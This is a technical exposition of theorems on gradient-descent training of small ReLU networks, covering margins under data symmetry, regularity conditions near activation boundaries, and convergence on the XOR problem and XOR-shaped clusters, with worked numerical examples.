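With H = 100, K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the running example satisfies the conditions used in the proof once the three points are added. By the time the positive neurons have grown 10,000-fold, the negative ones have grown only about 110-fold. With smaller starting weights, this growth lasts longer and the negative neurons matter less at the end of it.

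The other two points are closest to the decision boundary. They lie on opposite sides of the w* axis, so w* is still the best linear separator, but its margin has dropped from 0.63 to 0.1. The trained network's normalised margin is ε/2 = 0.05. Two equally large positive neurons at 35° on either side of w* would reach 0.10, because each would respond strongly to one of the two points.

Training cannot get there gradually. If two neurons spread out by less than 5.7° on either side of w*, both remain active on both points, so the network stays linear on them and the margin does not improve. Negative neurons don't help either, because both points have label +1, and a negative neuron can add at most α times as much to their combined margin as a positive neuron of the same size along w*. On symmetric data, some of the closest points have label −1, which lets a small negative neuron catch up.

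The loss still tends to zero here, and the network classifies every training point correctly, but training does not find the largest margin. The theorem on symmetric data is therefore a weak basis for any general claim about margins, because it depends on an exact tie that a slight change to the data can break.

The tendency towards linear boundaries seems more robust. Lyu and colleagues ran gradient descent with small steps on three planar datasets, only one of which was symmetric, and the boundary became linear each time. They also trained networks of 100 neurons on 10 to 100 random points in 50 dimensions, labelled by a linear rule. These points did not come in opposite pairs, but the networks' error rates on new data were always within two percentage points of the max-margin linear classifier's. With 50 training points, the rates were 5.9% for the network and 6.4% for the linear classifier,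 and with 100 points both were 2.9%. This suggests that the classifiers were similar, but it doesn't show that the networks had the largest normalised margin.

### Symmetry by data augmentation

Few datasets are symmetric as collected, but adding (−x, −y) for every (x, y) makes any dataset symmetric and doubles its size. Lyu and colleagues suggest this data augmentation when the labels are known to come from a linear classifier.

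If the true rule is linear and its boundary passes through the origin, the added labels are correct. The added points also leave w* and γ unchanged, because y w·x is the same for a point and its opposite. If the boundary misses the origin, the same construction works after appending a 1 to every input. The opposite of (x, 1) is then (−x, −1), and any linear rule with a bias gives it the opposite label. But no real input ends in −1, so the points added for training could not occur as real data.

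The justification is weaker when the rule is not known to be linear. For example, multiplying the pixel values of a handwritten 3 by −1 does not turn it into a 5. If the true rule gives x and −x the same label, as in the XOR pattern, augmentation gives the same input both labels, and no network can fit the result.

Augmentation can also rule out a better network on data that are separable. In the earlier example, the inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼) are both labelled +1, and a leaky ReLU network with α = 0.5 and two neurons along (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6) has a normalised margin of 0.156. After augmentation, (1, −¼) has label −1 although it is close to (1, ¼), and the best possible normalised margin is 0.094. Training finds the best network for the augmented data, but that network is linear because of the added points.

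The same is true of the dataset with the three added points. If we also add the opposite of every point, the theorem for symmetric data predicts the function 0.375 w*·x instead of ½φ(w*·x). The decision boundary doesn't change, and the normalised margin is 0.0375, which is lower than 0.05. This is the largest possible margin on the augmented dataset only because the networks that had larger margins before augmentation no longer do.

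If the rule is already known to be linear, augmentation is legitimate but of little practical use, since finding w* directly is a convex problem. The theorem is more useful for understanding training, because it gives a case in which a network of any width of at least two provably ends up with the linear fit, even though it could fit the data in many non-linear ways.

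## Data points kept off the coordinate axes and activation boundaries

Theorems on XOR data come with the condition that no data point is aligned with a coordinate axis. Tsoy and Konstantinov, for example, assume this for clusters with positive labels near (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and negative labels near (0, 1) and (0, −1). It is hard to see why this should matter, because the choice of coordinate axes can't affect training. A network's output depends only on dot products, which stay the same if we rotate all the inputs and weights by the same angle, and Gaussian starting weights have no preferred direction.

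### The axes stand in for the extremal directions

The axes matter only because the neurons end up pointing along them. During early alignment, small neurons turn towards extremal directions of the alignment function G. For tight XOR-shaped clusters, Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that |G| is largest in exactly four directions, (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). A neuron pointing along (1, 0) has a dot product of zero with the input (0, 1), so this input lies on the neuron's activation boundary, where the ReLU switches on or off.

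The general condition doesn't mention axes. A direction u is Δ-regular if

|u·x_i| ≥ Δ for every input x_i.

The theorem that follows aligned neurons as they grow requires this, for some positive Δ, of every direction to which the prominent neurons align. (Strictly, it requires |u·x_i| ≥ ξ + 2Δ, where ξ is the radius of the tiny ball over which the ReLU is averaged.)

The condition that matters is that no input is perpendicular to an extremal direction, and keeping the inputs off the coordinate axes does not ensure this. If we rotate the four points (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) by 30°, none of them lies on an axis any more, but the extremal directions rotate with them, and each is still perpendicular to two inputs. In three or more dimensions, avoiding the axes is also too weak a requirement. The input (1, 0, 0.1) lies on no axis, but it is perpendicular to (0, 1, 0) and so violates the condition.

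### The textbook XOR dataset has a corner

The simplest XOR dataset consists of exactly these four points, with label +1 for (±1, 0) and −1 for (0, ±1). For a ReLU neuron with input weights (p, q) and the logistic loss, the alignment function is

G(p, q) = (|p| − |q|)/8.

On the unit circle, G has a maximum with a corner at (1, 0). As the direction turns through (1, 0), the slope jumps from 1/8 to −1/8, because the neuron stops activating on one of the two negative inputs and starts activating on the other. Both inputs lie on the activation boundary of (1, 0), so the theorem does not cover the textbook dataset.

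A small shift of the points is enough to satisfy the condition. Replace the four points by eight, with label +1 for (±0.9, ±0.1) and label −1 for (±0.1, ±0.9). A neuron pointing near (1, 0) is active on the two positive points on the right and on the two negative points with first coordinate 0.1. Near this direction,

G(p, q) = (1.8p − 0.2p)/16 = 0.1p.

The formula holds within 6.3° of (1, 0), so the maximum is now smooth and the corners have moved to 6.3° on either side. The smallest absolute dot product between an input and an extremal direction is 0.1.

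### How gradient flow can branch

The gradient is not unique on a boundary. For the four exact points, the Clarke subdifferential of G at (1, 0) contains every vector (1/8, s) with s between −1/8 and 1/8. Gradient flow may follow any of these vectors, so the differential equation may not determine a single path.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with the loss −|θ·w|, where w is a fixed vector. A path that starts at θ = 0 can stay there for any length of time and then leave in the direction of w or −w, and all of these paths are valid gradient flows. This branching can happen only on a ridge, where the loss falls on both sides. In a valley, the loss rises on both sides, so the path stays at the bottom. At what they call a refraction edge, the loss falls in the same direction on both sides, so the path bends as it crosses the edge but doesn't branch.

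The labels help determine which of these a boundary is. To first order, the data point (x_i, y_i) contributes a positive multiple of −a_j y_i φ(w_j·x_i) to the loss as a function of w_j. If a_j and y_i have the same sign, this contribution bends downwards at the boundary and can create a ridge, but if they have opposite signs, it bends upwards and cannot.

On the four exact XOR points, neurons with positive output weights align to (±1, 0), where the inputs on the boundary have negative labels, so these neurons are in a valley. For example, one that starts with balanced weights and input weights (0.0006, 0.0008) moves parallel to (1, −1) until it reaches (0.0014, 0), then slides along the axis. Its norm has grown by only 40% by the time it is perfectly aligned. On the eight shifted points, a neuron gets ever closer to the axis but never reaches it, so the corner on the four exact points speeds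 up alignment.

A neuron that has a negative output weight and points exactly along (1, 0) would be on a ridge. A randomly initialized neuron points in this direction with probability zero, and neurons with negative output weights that start on either side of the ridge move away from it. So in the small-weight approximation, early alignment on the textbook dataset almost surely never branches, although the theorem excludes this dataset.

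Branching can also affect neurons whose weights are all zero. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) point out that such a neuron can leave zero at an uncontrollable time and in an uncontrollable direction. They rule this out by assuming that a neuron that reaches zero stays there. Common software has the same effect because it sets the slope of the ReLU at zero to 0. Starting with |a_j| = ‖w_j‖ > 0 also avoids the problem.

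### What keeps an aligned neuron in place

Tsoy and Konstantinov avoid branching by averaging the ReLU over a tiny ball, which makes the gradient unique. They still need regularity to show that neurons stay aligned while growing.

Let u be an extremal direction, and let λ be the value of |G| there. If no input is close to the activation boundary of u, the gradient of G is the same for all nearby directions and equals λu or −λu. A prominent neuron at a small angle α to u therefore turns back towards u at the rate λ sin α. As the weights grow, the network's outputs change the slopes of the loss, which disturbs the gradient. If M is the largest weight (the largest |a_j| or ‖w_j‖), the disturbance is at most about mM²/4 for a network of m neurons, so the neuron strays from u by an angle at most of order mM²/λ. As long as this angle is smaller than Δ, the neuron cannot cross a boundary, which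 justifies the assumption of a constant gradient.

This argument fails when an input lies on the boundary. On the textbook dataset, the gradients on the two sides of (1, 0) are (1/8, −1/8) and (1/8, 1/8), each 45° away from the extremal direction. The proof also compares the large network with a smaller one and relies on their gradients being almost equal when their neurons point in almost the same direction. But when two directions are on opposite sides of a boundary, the gradients of a plain ReLU network differ by a fixed amount, however close the directions are.

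Tsoy and Konstantinov call the assumption "rather mild". In their view, the proof essentially needs it only to show that |G| doesn't bend upwards near u, meaning that its matrix of second derivatives has no positive eigenvalue there. The textbook dataset should meet this condition because its corner bends downwards, so its exclusion looks like a limitation of the proof rather than a sign that training would fail.

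Inputs near an activation boundary are a bigger problem when their label has the same sign as the neuron's output weight. If a neuron with a positive output weight drifts across the boundary of an input with a positive label and becomes active on it, that input pulls the neuron further from its original direction, whereas an input with a negative label would push it back.

### Related conditions in other theorems

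For separable, symmetric data, the extremal directions are those of μ and −μ, where μ is the average of y_i x_i. Assumption 4.5 of Lyu and colleagues requires μ·x_i to be nonzero for every i. For a finite dataset, this is equivalent to Δ-regularity for some unspecified Δ. In the earlier example with μ = (0.7, 0.2), Δ can be as large as 0.52.

The condition can fail even when the data are separable. Suppose one positive input has length 1 and lies at 0°, another has length ½ and lies at 120°, and the dataset also contains their opposites with negative labels. A line can separate the classes, but μ points at 30°, perpendicular to the two shorter inputs. Slightly changing the length of either positive input and its opposite removes the problem.

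Their Assumption 4.6 is harder to check. It states that gradient flow never branches if it starts from small, balanced weights, with all positive neurons sharing one direction close to μ and all negative neurons sharing one close to −μ. Because it concerns all of the training that follows, computing a few dot products is not enough to verify it. The comparison with a two-neuron network depends on this assumption. Lyu and colleagues show that branching is impossible on orthogonally separable data, where the pushes on a neuron never conflict and every boundary is therefore a refraction edge. They leave replacing the assumption for other data to future work.

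Boursier and Flammarion (2024) instead assume that the inputs and targets come from a joint probability density, so exact coincidences have probability zero. Taken literally, this assumption also rules out labels of ±1 and inputs with an appended 1, but they note that their theorem also holds for fixed data that satisfy a few lemmas. The lemmas allow an extremal direction to lie on an activation boundary if small changes in the gradient cannot dislodge a neuron there. The textbook XOR dataset still doesn't satisfy them, because the two inputs on the boundary, (0, 1) and (0, −1), are linearly dependent.

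Their 2025 paper on noisy linear targets requires a gap that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. For some c > 0, every input must satisfy

|x·β| > c‖x‖/√d,

where β is the vector that generates the targets. For β of length 1 and c = 0.1, this excludes about 8% of standard Gaussian inputs in high dimensions. An example that satisfies the condition is a distribution in which the component of x along β is always close to 1 or −1. Boursier and Flammarion themselves call the condition "quite restrictive". They need it because the cone of directions around β in which no input switches on or off would otherwise shrink to nothing as the number of data points grows.

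### How mild the condition is

Random perturbation satisfies the condition with probability one in some cases. On symmetric data, it is enough to perturb each pair of opposite points so that they stay opposite, because μ·x_i is then almost surely nonzero. The same is true of XOR-shaped clusters if the shifts preserve their symmetry, since a random coordinate is almost surely nonzero.

But if the points move independently, a corner can remain. For example, if the positive points stay at (±1, 0) and the negative ones move to (0.1, 1) and (−0.05, −1), the maximum of G near (1, 0) moves to the direction of (1, −0.05), which is perpendicular to the second negative point. The slope of G there is about 0.006 on one side and −0.12 on the other. Neither slope is zero, so small further changes to the data move the corner without removing it. For small sideways shifts of the two negative points, the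 maximum is smooth only if both points move to the same side. If the shifts are independent and each is equally likely to go left or right, this happens half the time.

Even when the condition holds, a small Δ weakens the theorem, because the analysis covers training only until the neurons' weights reach a size of order √Δ. On the eight shifted points, Δ can be almost 0.05. If we ignore the theorem's restriction to odd dimensions, the formula in the proof then ends the analysis for four neurons when the largest weight is about 0.05 and the network's outputs are only about 0.002. Reducing Δ by a factor of 100 makes the weights at that point 10 times smaller and the outputs 100 times smaller.

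The starting weights may also have to be much smaller. The averaging radius ξ must be less than the smallest |u·x_i|, and the proof gets worse as ξ shrinks. If the neurons have size r at the end of early alignment, the error in their direction is of order r^κ, with

κ = 2/(b/λ − 1).

Here b measures how fast the gradient of G can change as a neuron turns, and it grows like 1/ξ. If b is 101 times λ, then κ = 0.02, and an error of 0.1 requires r to be about 10⁻⁵⁰, ignoring constants. The starting weights have to be even smaller. Tsoy and Konstantinov remark that ξ could be far below machine precision, which would make their activation indistinguishable from a ReLU in practice. But with ξ = 10⁻¹⁶, the same formula would require starting weights with about 10¹⁵ zeros after the decimal point. Training probably doesn't need weights this small, since the formula reflects only what the proof can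 guarantee.

The 2024 theorem of Boursier and Flammarion is much less sensitive to the gap. When the gap determines how small the starting weights must be, a gap 100 times smaller requires weights only about 10 times smaller, for the most favourable choice of constants.

A fixed gap between the data points and the axes is unrealistic for large datasets. Suppose the sideways coordinate in each XOR cluster is uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1. Among 1,000 independent points, the smallest absolute value of this coordinate is typically about 0.0001, and the probability that all 1,000 absolute values are at least 0.001 is only about 0.00004. As the number of points n grows, the gap shrinks like 1/n, and so does the output size up to which the proof can track the network.

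Training doesn't seem to need the gap, at least for linear targets. The 2025 paper's experiments broadly agreed with its theorem on large datasets, even though their Gaussian inputs had no gap. Boursier and Flammarion expect that additional extremal directions can appear without the gap, but that all of them lie close to the two main ones. When a neuron crosses a boundary in a large dataset, its gradient changes only slightly, because each of the n data points contributes only 1/n of the total. A proof that used this would have to control the combined effect of many small changes, whereas existing proofs rule out any crossing.

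## The smallest datasets that no line can separate

The textbook XOR dataset fails the regularity condition of the previous section, but it is small enough for a direct proof of convergence. If we rotate its four points by 45° and scale them up, they become (1, 1) and (−1, −1) with label +1, and (−1, 1) and (1, −1) with label −1.

No line separates the two labels. A separating line would need a w and b that make all four numbers y_i(w·x_i + b) positive. The vectors y_i x_i add up to zero, and so do the labels, so these four numbers add up to zero for any w and b and cannot all be positive.

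The proof for separable data fails on XOR data because it relies on every update moving each neuron with a positive output weight along the same vector w*. On XOR data, the numbers y_i u·x_i add up to zero for every direction u, so at least one data point pushes the neurons active on it against u. Later updates can therefore undo earlier progress, and counting updates no longer bounds the training time.

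Studies of local minima often use XOR, and their results seem to conflict. *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (2018) reviews studies that found a single minimum for one version of the smallest network that can compute XOR, but suboptimal minima for some larger networks. It notes that the studies often used different loss functions. *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error* (2019) mentions a finding that the number of local minima grows with the size of the hidden layer. Such minima matter only if training reaches them.

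### Four points and four groups of neurons

*Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?* (Brutzkus and Globerson, 2018) gave the first proof that gradient descent can solve this problem. The network has k neurons with output weight 1, k with output weight −1, and no biases. Gradient descent trains only the input weights, using the hinge loss summed over all four points. The step size η is below 1/(2k), and the starting weights are so small that a single step is larger than they are.

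The inputs form two opposite pairs, and every neuron is active on exactly one point of each pair. A neuron with output weight 1 therefore starts active on one positive and one negative point. Suppose these are (1, 1) and (−1, 1). As long as the output at (1, 1) is below 1, each step adds η(1, 1) to the neuron's weights, which raises its dot product with (1, 1) by 2η.

The negative point subtracts η(−1, 1). This change is perpendicular to (1, 1), so it does not affect the neuron's progress in that direction, but it makes the neuron inactive on (−1, 1) and active on (1, −1). The next step then subtracts η(1, −1), which cancels the previous change. The neuron zigzags across the activation boundary as it grows, whereas under gradient flow it would slide along the boundary.

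The neurons thus fall into four groups, one for each data point. Each neuron belongs to the point on which it starts out active and whose label has the same sign as the neuron's output weight (1 or −1). Each group has its own direction of progress, and no update moves the group backwards along it. These four directions replace the single direction w*, but the argument relies on the two pairs of points being at right angles to each other.

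The number of updates is easy to bound if every group has k/2 neurons. Each update on a point raises its own group's contribution by ηk, while the neurons with the opposite output weight can reduce the margin there by at most 2η each, or 2ηk in total. A point therefore reaches a margin of 1 for good after at most

1/(ηk) + 2

updates, which is 6 for k = 50 and η = 0.005. (The bound displayed in the paper does not depend on the step size. That seems to be a slip, since very small steps cannot raise the output to 1 in a fixed number of updates.) At the end, every neuron points roughly towards its group's data point. If η is 0.01/k, the angle between them is at most 14°.

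Training fails if one of the groups is empty. For example, if no neuron with output weight 1 starts active on (1, 1), all k of them are active on (−1, −1), and updates on that point only move them further from (1, 1). The output at (1, 1) then never rises above zero. Each neuron starts on either side with probability ½, so all four groups have at least one member with probability

(1 − 2^(1−k))².

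For k = 2, this probability is only 25%, although four neurons are enough to represent a solution. It rises to 88% for k = 5 and 99.6% for k = 10. Brutzkus and Globerson prove convergence with a probability of at least 99.7% for k above 16. Extra width makes an empty group less likely and also evens out the groups' relative sizes, so that no point depends on just a few neurons.

They saw a similar effect in a harder task, where a convolutional network has to detect XOR patterns in a longer input by applying the same neurons to every part of it. The narrowest network they tried classified all its training examples correctly in 62 of 100 runs, and the widest did so in all 100.

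### Three points on a line

XOR becomes a one-dimensional problem if we project the four points onto the line through (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both points labeled −1 land in the middle, and after rescaling, the inputs are −1, 0 and 1 with labels +1, −1 and +1. No linear function with a constant term classifies all three correctly, because its value at 0 is the average of its values at −1 and 1.

Nguyen and colleagues analyse gradient descent on these three points for the network

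f(x) = [wx + b]₊ + [−wx + b]₊ + g,

where [z]₊ stands for max(0, z). The two neurons have opposite input weights, w and −w, and share a bias b. Their output weights are fixed at 1, and g is a bias added to the output. Training minimises the sum of the three logistic losses and sets the slope of the ReLU at zero to 0.

What the network can do depends on how |w| compares with b:

| Region | Condition | Output at −1 and 1 | Output at 0 |
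|---|---|---|---|
| Active cone | \|w\| > \|b\| | \|w\| + b + g | 2[b]₊ + g |
| Dead region | b ≤ −\|w\| | g | g |
| Linear region | b > \|w\| | 2b + g | 2b + g |

Outside the active cone, the network outputs the same number z at all three points, so every perfect classifier lies inside the cone. The loss outside it is 2 ln(1 + e^(−z)) + ln(1 + e^z), which has a minimum of ln(27/4), or about 1.91, at z = ln 2. In the dead region, both neurons are inactive on all three points, so training can change only g, and the parameters never leave the region.

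Inside the cone, let u be the margin at the two endpoints and v the margin at the middle point. Both are dot products with the vector (|w|, b, g):

- u = (1, 1, 1)·(|w|, b, g);
- v = (0, 0, −1)·(|w|, b, g) if b ≤ 0;
- v = (0, −2, −1)·(|w|, b, g) if b > 0.

The loss is 2 ln(1 + e^(−u)) + ln(1 + e^(−v)). Minimizing it is logistic regression (training a linear classifier with the logistic loss), except that the middle point's feature vector switches whenever b changes sign.

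Every update again moves (|w|, b, g) forward along a common direction, (2, 0, −1), because this vector has a dot product of exactly 1 with all three feature vectors. The direction lies in the space of the network's weights, where the ReLU has made the data separable, and the argument holds only while training stays in the cone.

### Staying in the cone

Let B = 1/(1 + e^u) and A = 1/(1 + e^v), which measure how strongly an endpoint and the middle point push. One step of gradient descent inside the cone changes the weights as follows:

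- |w| increases by 2ηB;
- b increases by 2ηB, and decreases by 2ηA if it was positive;
- g increases by 2ηB − ηA.

The difference |w| − b never shrinks, so training cannot pass from the cone into the linear region. It can leave only by a step that makes b ≤ −|w|, which puts it in the dead region for good. Nguyen and colleagues show that this never happens with a constant step size if training starts in the cone and meets one of two conditions:

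1. η ≤ |w|/2 at the start;
2. η ≤ 1 and 2g < |w| + b at the start.

Under the first condition, a step lowers |w| + b by less than 2η, because A is below 1. That is too little to bring |w| + b to zero when b is positive, and when b is zero or negative, |w| + b can only rise. |w| also never decreases, so the first condition continues to hold. The second condition limits how badly the network can misclassify the middle point compared with the endpoints, and it also holds throughout training.

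Take the starting point (w, b, g) = (1, 0, 0) with η = 0.5, which meets both conditions. The margins are u = 1 and v = 0, so B = 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.269 and A = 0.5. Since b is not positive, the step gives

- w = 1 + 0.269 ≈ 1.27;
- b = 0 + 0.269 ≈ 0.27;
- g = 0 + 0.269 − 0.25 ≈ 0.02.

The loss rises from about 1.32 to 1.39, even though the theorem guarantees convergence from here. The endpoints have pushed b above zero, which switches on both neurons at the middle point and raises the output there from 0 to 0.56. The step still makes progress along (2, 0, −1), since 2|w| − g has grown from 2 to 2.52. The next step leads to about (1.44, −0.19, −0.12), where the loss is 1.19 and the network classifies all three points correctly.

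Without either condition, a single step can take gradient descent into the dead region. With η = 1, for example, it moves from (0.1, 0.05, 2) to about (0.31, −1.52, 1.32), which is in that region.

Training that starts in the linear region sometimes reaches the cone. In the linear region, w stays fixed while b and g change, and b falls as long as the common output is above ln 2. If the output would still be above ln 2 when b reaches |w|, and the step size meets similar conditions, training enters the cone and stays there. This happens from (1, 2, 0) with η = 0.5, for example. But points in the linear region with 2b + g = ln 2 are stationary, and a network that starts with w = 0 can never enter the cone because its two neurons are identical.

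### The loss and the boundary in the long run

Inside the cone, the loss is a convex function of (|w|, b, g), despite the kink at b = 0. Nguyen and colleagues use this to bound the average loss over the first T steps by a constant times (ln T + η + ‖θ_0‖)²/(ηT), where θ_0 is the starting point. Their proof tracks the distance to a distant point on the ray through (2, 0, −1), where the loss is almost zero.

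They also determine the long-run behaviour exactly. For any constant step size that keeps training in the cone, the loss after t steps approaches

5/(ηt).

A rough calculation explains the 5. While b stays near zero, the middle point's push A settles at three times an endpoint's push B. Each step lowers b by 4ηB when b is positive and raises it by 2ηB otherwise, so b must be positive on about one step in three. On average, |w| then rises by 2ηB per step and g falls by ηB, which matches the direction (2, 0, −1). The endpoint margin u therefore grows by ηB per step. Since B is close to e^(−u), this gives e^u ≈ ηt. Each endpoint contributes e^(−u) to the loss and the middle point contributes 3e^(−u), so the total loss is about 5/(ηt).

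The network's output, divided by ln(ηt), approaches 2|x| − 1, so the decision boundary tends to |x| = ½, halfway between the classes. Convergence is slow, and with η = 0.5 the theorem's formula gives a boundary of about 0.45 after 1,000 steps and 0.48 after a million.

Unlike Lyu and Li's finite-step theorem, this result covers an actual ReLU and allows steps large enough to raise the loss. Even larger steps can work, including when neither condition holds. From (0.2, 0.1, −0.1) with η = 256, the loss jumps to about 96 after one step and drops to about 10⁻¹⁴ after the second. The step size can also grow during training. If it is always |w|/4, the loss falls like 10/(t ln t), which is eventually faster than with any constant step size.

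### Untying the two hidden weights

The network above has much of the solution built in, because |x| minus a constant already separates the three points. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also consider two independent weights:

f(x) = [w_1 x + b]₊ + [w_2 x + b]₊ + g.

A perfect classifier must now have weights of opposite sign, both larger than |b| in absolute value. If the weights start with the same sign, one has to change sign during training.

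Even weights that start in the right region can leave it, however small the steps. In the tied network, both endpoints push the shared weight, so |w| grows at least as fast as b. With untied weights, each endpoint pushes only one of the two weights, but both push b. If the output starts far below zero, the middle point barely pushes, so b grows almost twice as fast as the weights.

For example, gradient flow from w_1 = 1, w_2 = −1, b = 0.9 and g = −5 leaves the region at about time 0.12. Both neurons are then active on all three points, and the loss tends to ln(27/4). The tied network with initial values w = 1, b = 0.9 and g = −5 computes the same function at the start, but gradient flow brings its loss to zero.

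A local guarantee still holds. For step sizes up to 1, training converges if (w_1, w_2, b, g) starts at least 45.1 units along the direction (2, −2, 0, −1) and at most 24.1 units to the side of it. This region includes some weights that misclassify a point, but on the part of the ray inside it, the loss is already below 10⁻⁶. The theorem is therefore of little use for training from small random weights.

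Nguyen and colleagues looked for the same two outcomes, success or dead neurons, in networks with 16 hidden neurons trained on a few dozen handwritten 4s and 7s. Of 30 runs, 23 fitted the data and the other seven ended with every neuron inactive on every image. These images are linearly separable, so the runs don't test the difficulty that XOR adds.

### Two neurons on the full XOR problem

The smallest two-layer ReLU network with biases that can classify XOR has two hidden neurons. The output of a single neuron plus a constant only rises or only falls along one direction, so its decision boundary is a straight line.

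*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* reports a September 2026 experiment that trained 1,000 networks of this minimal width, two neurons, on the four XOR points from independent random starting weights. Only 296 reached a loss below 10⁻¹². All weights and biases were trainable, including an output bias, and the optimiser was Adam on the full dataset instead of plain gradient descent.

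These 296 networks form six clusters, and each cluster corresponds to one type of solution. In every type, the two neurons' weight vectors lie on the same line through the origin, along one of the two diagonals of the square. The network therefore depends on a single projection u of the input, which places the four points at −√2, 0 and √2, with two of them at 0. In other words, all six types reduce XOR to three points on a line:

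| How the two neurons are arranged | Networks, by type |
|---|---|
| Opposite directions, both activation boundaries through the origin | 88 and 83 |
| Same direction, one boundary through the origin and one through a data point | 34, 34, 32 and 25 |

The two most common types compute |u| − 1/√2 along one diagonal and 1/√2 − |u| along the other, up to scaling. The first has the same form as the tied network with b = 0, so training often produces the symmetry that Nguyen and colleagues built into their model, even when the model doesn't impose it. In the four rarer types, the output weights have opposite signs and one has twice the magnitude of the other. An example is 2[u]₊ − [u + √2]₊ + 1/√2, which is positive at −√2 and √2 and negative at 0. Other optimisers or starting weights might lead to further types.

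With a success rate of about 30%, the smallest network able to represent XOR is a poor choice for learning it. The rate is close to the 25% for four neurons without biases, but the two settings differ too much for a direct comparison. In the four-neuron case, the proof shows that training fails because a data point has no suitable neuron at the start. No comparable theorem covers two neurons with trainable biases and output weights, where neurons can change sides and output weights can change sign during training.

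## XOR-shaped clusters

Replacing each point in the four-point XOR problem with a cluster of any size makes the problem more realistic. Tsoy and Konstantinov study this case in the second half of their paper. Their alignment theorems hold for almost any data, but only until the weights reach a small fixed size. To find out where training ends, they have to restrict the data, because the lack of convergence guarantees for non-convex models "necessitates at least some assumptions on the train data". They conclude that a wide network started from small weights ends up equivalent to four neurons, one per cluster. This conclusion assumes, without proof, that a network of four neurons converges to a particular limit.

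### Four conditions on the data

Let e1 and e2 be the unit vectors along the first two coordinates. Assumption 5.1 has four parts:

1. Clusters: every input lies within a distance δ < √2/2 of e1, −e1, e2 or −e2. Inputs near ±e1 have label +1, and inputs near ±e2 have label −1.
2. Reflections: the set of inputs stays the same if we flip the sign of every first coordinate, of every second coordinate, or of all the remaining coordinates together.
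3. Swap: the set of inputs also stays the same if we exchange the first two coordinates of every input.
4. Non-alignment: for some Δ > 0, the first two coordinates of every input are at least ξ + 2Δ in absolute value. Here ξ is again the radius of the tiny ball over which the ReLU is averaged.

The following eight points satisfy all four conditions: (±0.95, ±0.05) with label +1 and (±0.05, ±0.95) with label −1. Each point is about 0.071 away from the nearest centre, so δ = 0.071 is enough. Flipping the sign of either coordinate gives another point in the set with the same label, and swapping the coordinates gives one with the opposite label. The smallest coordinate in absolute value is 0.05, so ξ = 0.01 and Δ = 0.02 work, for example.

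For a neuron with input weights (p, q), the alignment function of these points is

G(p, q) = [max(0.95|p|, 0.05|q|) − max(0.05|p|, 0.95|q|)] / 8.

G is (0.95 − 0.05)/8 = 0.1125 at ±e1, −0.1125 at ±e2, and 0 on the two diagonals, where |p| = |q|. It falls throughout the turn from e1 to e2, so it has exactly four extremal directions, the maxima at ±e1 and the minima at ±e2, and |G| is the same at all four.

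The alignment theorem requires an odd number of dimensions, so it doesn't cover points in the plane. Using each point twice, with third coordinates 0.05 and −0.05, gives 16 points that satisfy the four conditions in three dimensions. The values of G at ±e1 and ±e2 don't change.

### What each condition does

Lemma 5.2 uses the cluster condition to find the four extremal directions for general data of this kind. It needs δ + ξ < 1/6 so that a neuron at a maximum of G is active on all of one positive cluster and none of the opposite one. For the plain ReLU, this limit seems to be an artefact of the proof. The maxima of G stay at ±e1 if we replace 0.95 and 0.05 in its formula with any a > b ≥ 0. A dataset that satisfies the symmetry conditions is a union of such groups of points. The important condition is that no cluster crosses a diagonal, which δ < √2/2 ensures.

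If a cluster crosses a diagonal, the predicted solution no longer fits the data. The four-neuron limit computes a multiple of |x_1| − |x_2|, where x_1 and x_2 are the coordinates of the input. For a positively labeled point at (0.4, 0.6), the difference is −0.2, so the network would misclassify it.

The reflections keep the extremal directions exactly on the axes. If we replace the point (0.95, −0.05) with a second copy of (0.95, 0.05), the maximum of G moves from e1 to a direction 3.0° above it, which is perpendicular to two of the negative inputs. Those two inputs then lie on the activation boundary of an aligned neuron, where the theorem on the growth of aligned neurons doesn't apply. Reflecting the first coordinate also gives the clusters at e1 and −e1 the same pull. Reflecting the remaining coordinates keeps the neurons of the four-neuron network in the plane of e1 and e2.

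The swap condition makes |G| equal at ±e1 and ±e2. Without it, the two values can differ, and the theorem's limiting network then contains only the neurons in the directions where |G| is larger. For example, if the dataset contains every positive point twice, G is 0.154 at ±e1 and −0.071 at ±e2. By the time the positive neurons have grown 10,000-fold, the negative ones have grown only about 70-fold. In the limit of tiny starting weights, the theorem therefore predicts a network of two positive neurons, whose output is never negative. The negative neurons may well catch up later, because the loss on the negative points stays high, but the theorem does not cover that stage of training.

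Non-alignment keeps the inputs off the activation boundaries of the aligned neurons, as explained in the section on activation boundaries. Proposition 5.8, on the margin of the limit, also uses this assumption, because small changes to the weights must not switch any neuron on or off there.

The two symmetry conditions are the least realistic, since a random sample almost never satisfies them exactly. Data augmentation could enforce them by adding every reflected and swapped copy of each point, but only if we already knew which two coordinates matter and that swapping them reverses the label, which is most of what the network has to learn.

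### The chance of finding all four directions

In the eight-point example, a neuron with a positive output weight turns towards e1 if its first coordinate starts out positive and towards −e1 if it starts out negative. A neuron with a negative output weight turns towards e2 or −e2, depending on its second coordinate. With random signs and directions, the four outcomes are equally likely, so m neurons cover all four directions with probability

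1 − 4(¾)^m + 6(½)^m − 4(¼)^m.

This probability is 9% for 4 neurons, 78% for 10, 98.7% for 20 and 99.9% for 30. Brutzkus and Globerson's four-point result gives a slightly higher probability, 99.6% for 20 neurons, because they fix the number of neurons with each output sign. The required width doesn't depend on the number of data points, so 21 neurons are always enough to keep the failure probability below 1%.

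For general clusters, Lemma 5.3 gives a probability of about 1 − 4(¾)^m when the clusters are tight and the network is wide. The lemma also states a lower bound close to (1 − (¾)^m)⁴, calculated as if the four directions were independent. This bound is too high for narrow networks. With three neurons it is 11%, but the true probability is zero because three neurons cannot cover four directions.

### A theorem with an unproved premise

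After early alignment, the wide network behaves like a network with one neuron per extremal direction. Tsoy and Konstantinov would like to follow this four-neuron network to the end of training, but they can't prove where it goes. They assume it instead. According to Assumption 5.4, the four-neuron network converges in direction to a balanced limit, in which the neurons point exactly along e1, −e1, e2 and −e2 and all have the same size. If the vector of all weights has length 1, this limit computes

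f(x) = (|x_1| − |x_2|)/8,

and its decision boundary consists of the two diagonals.

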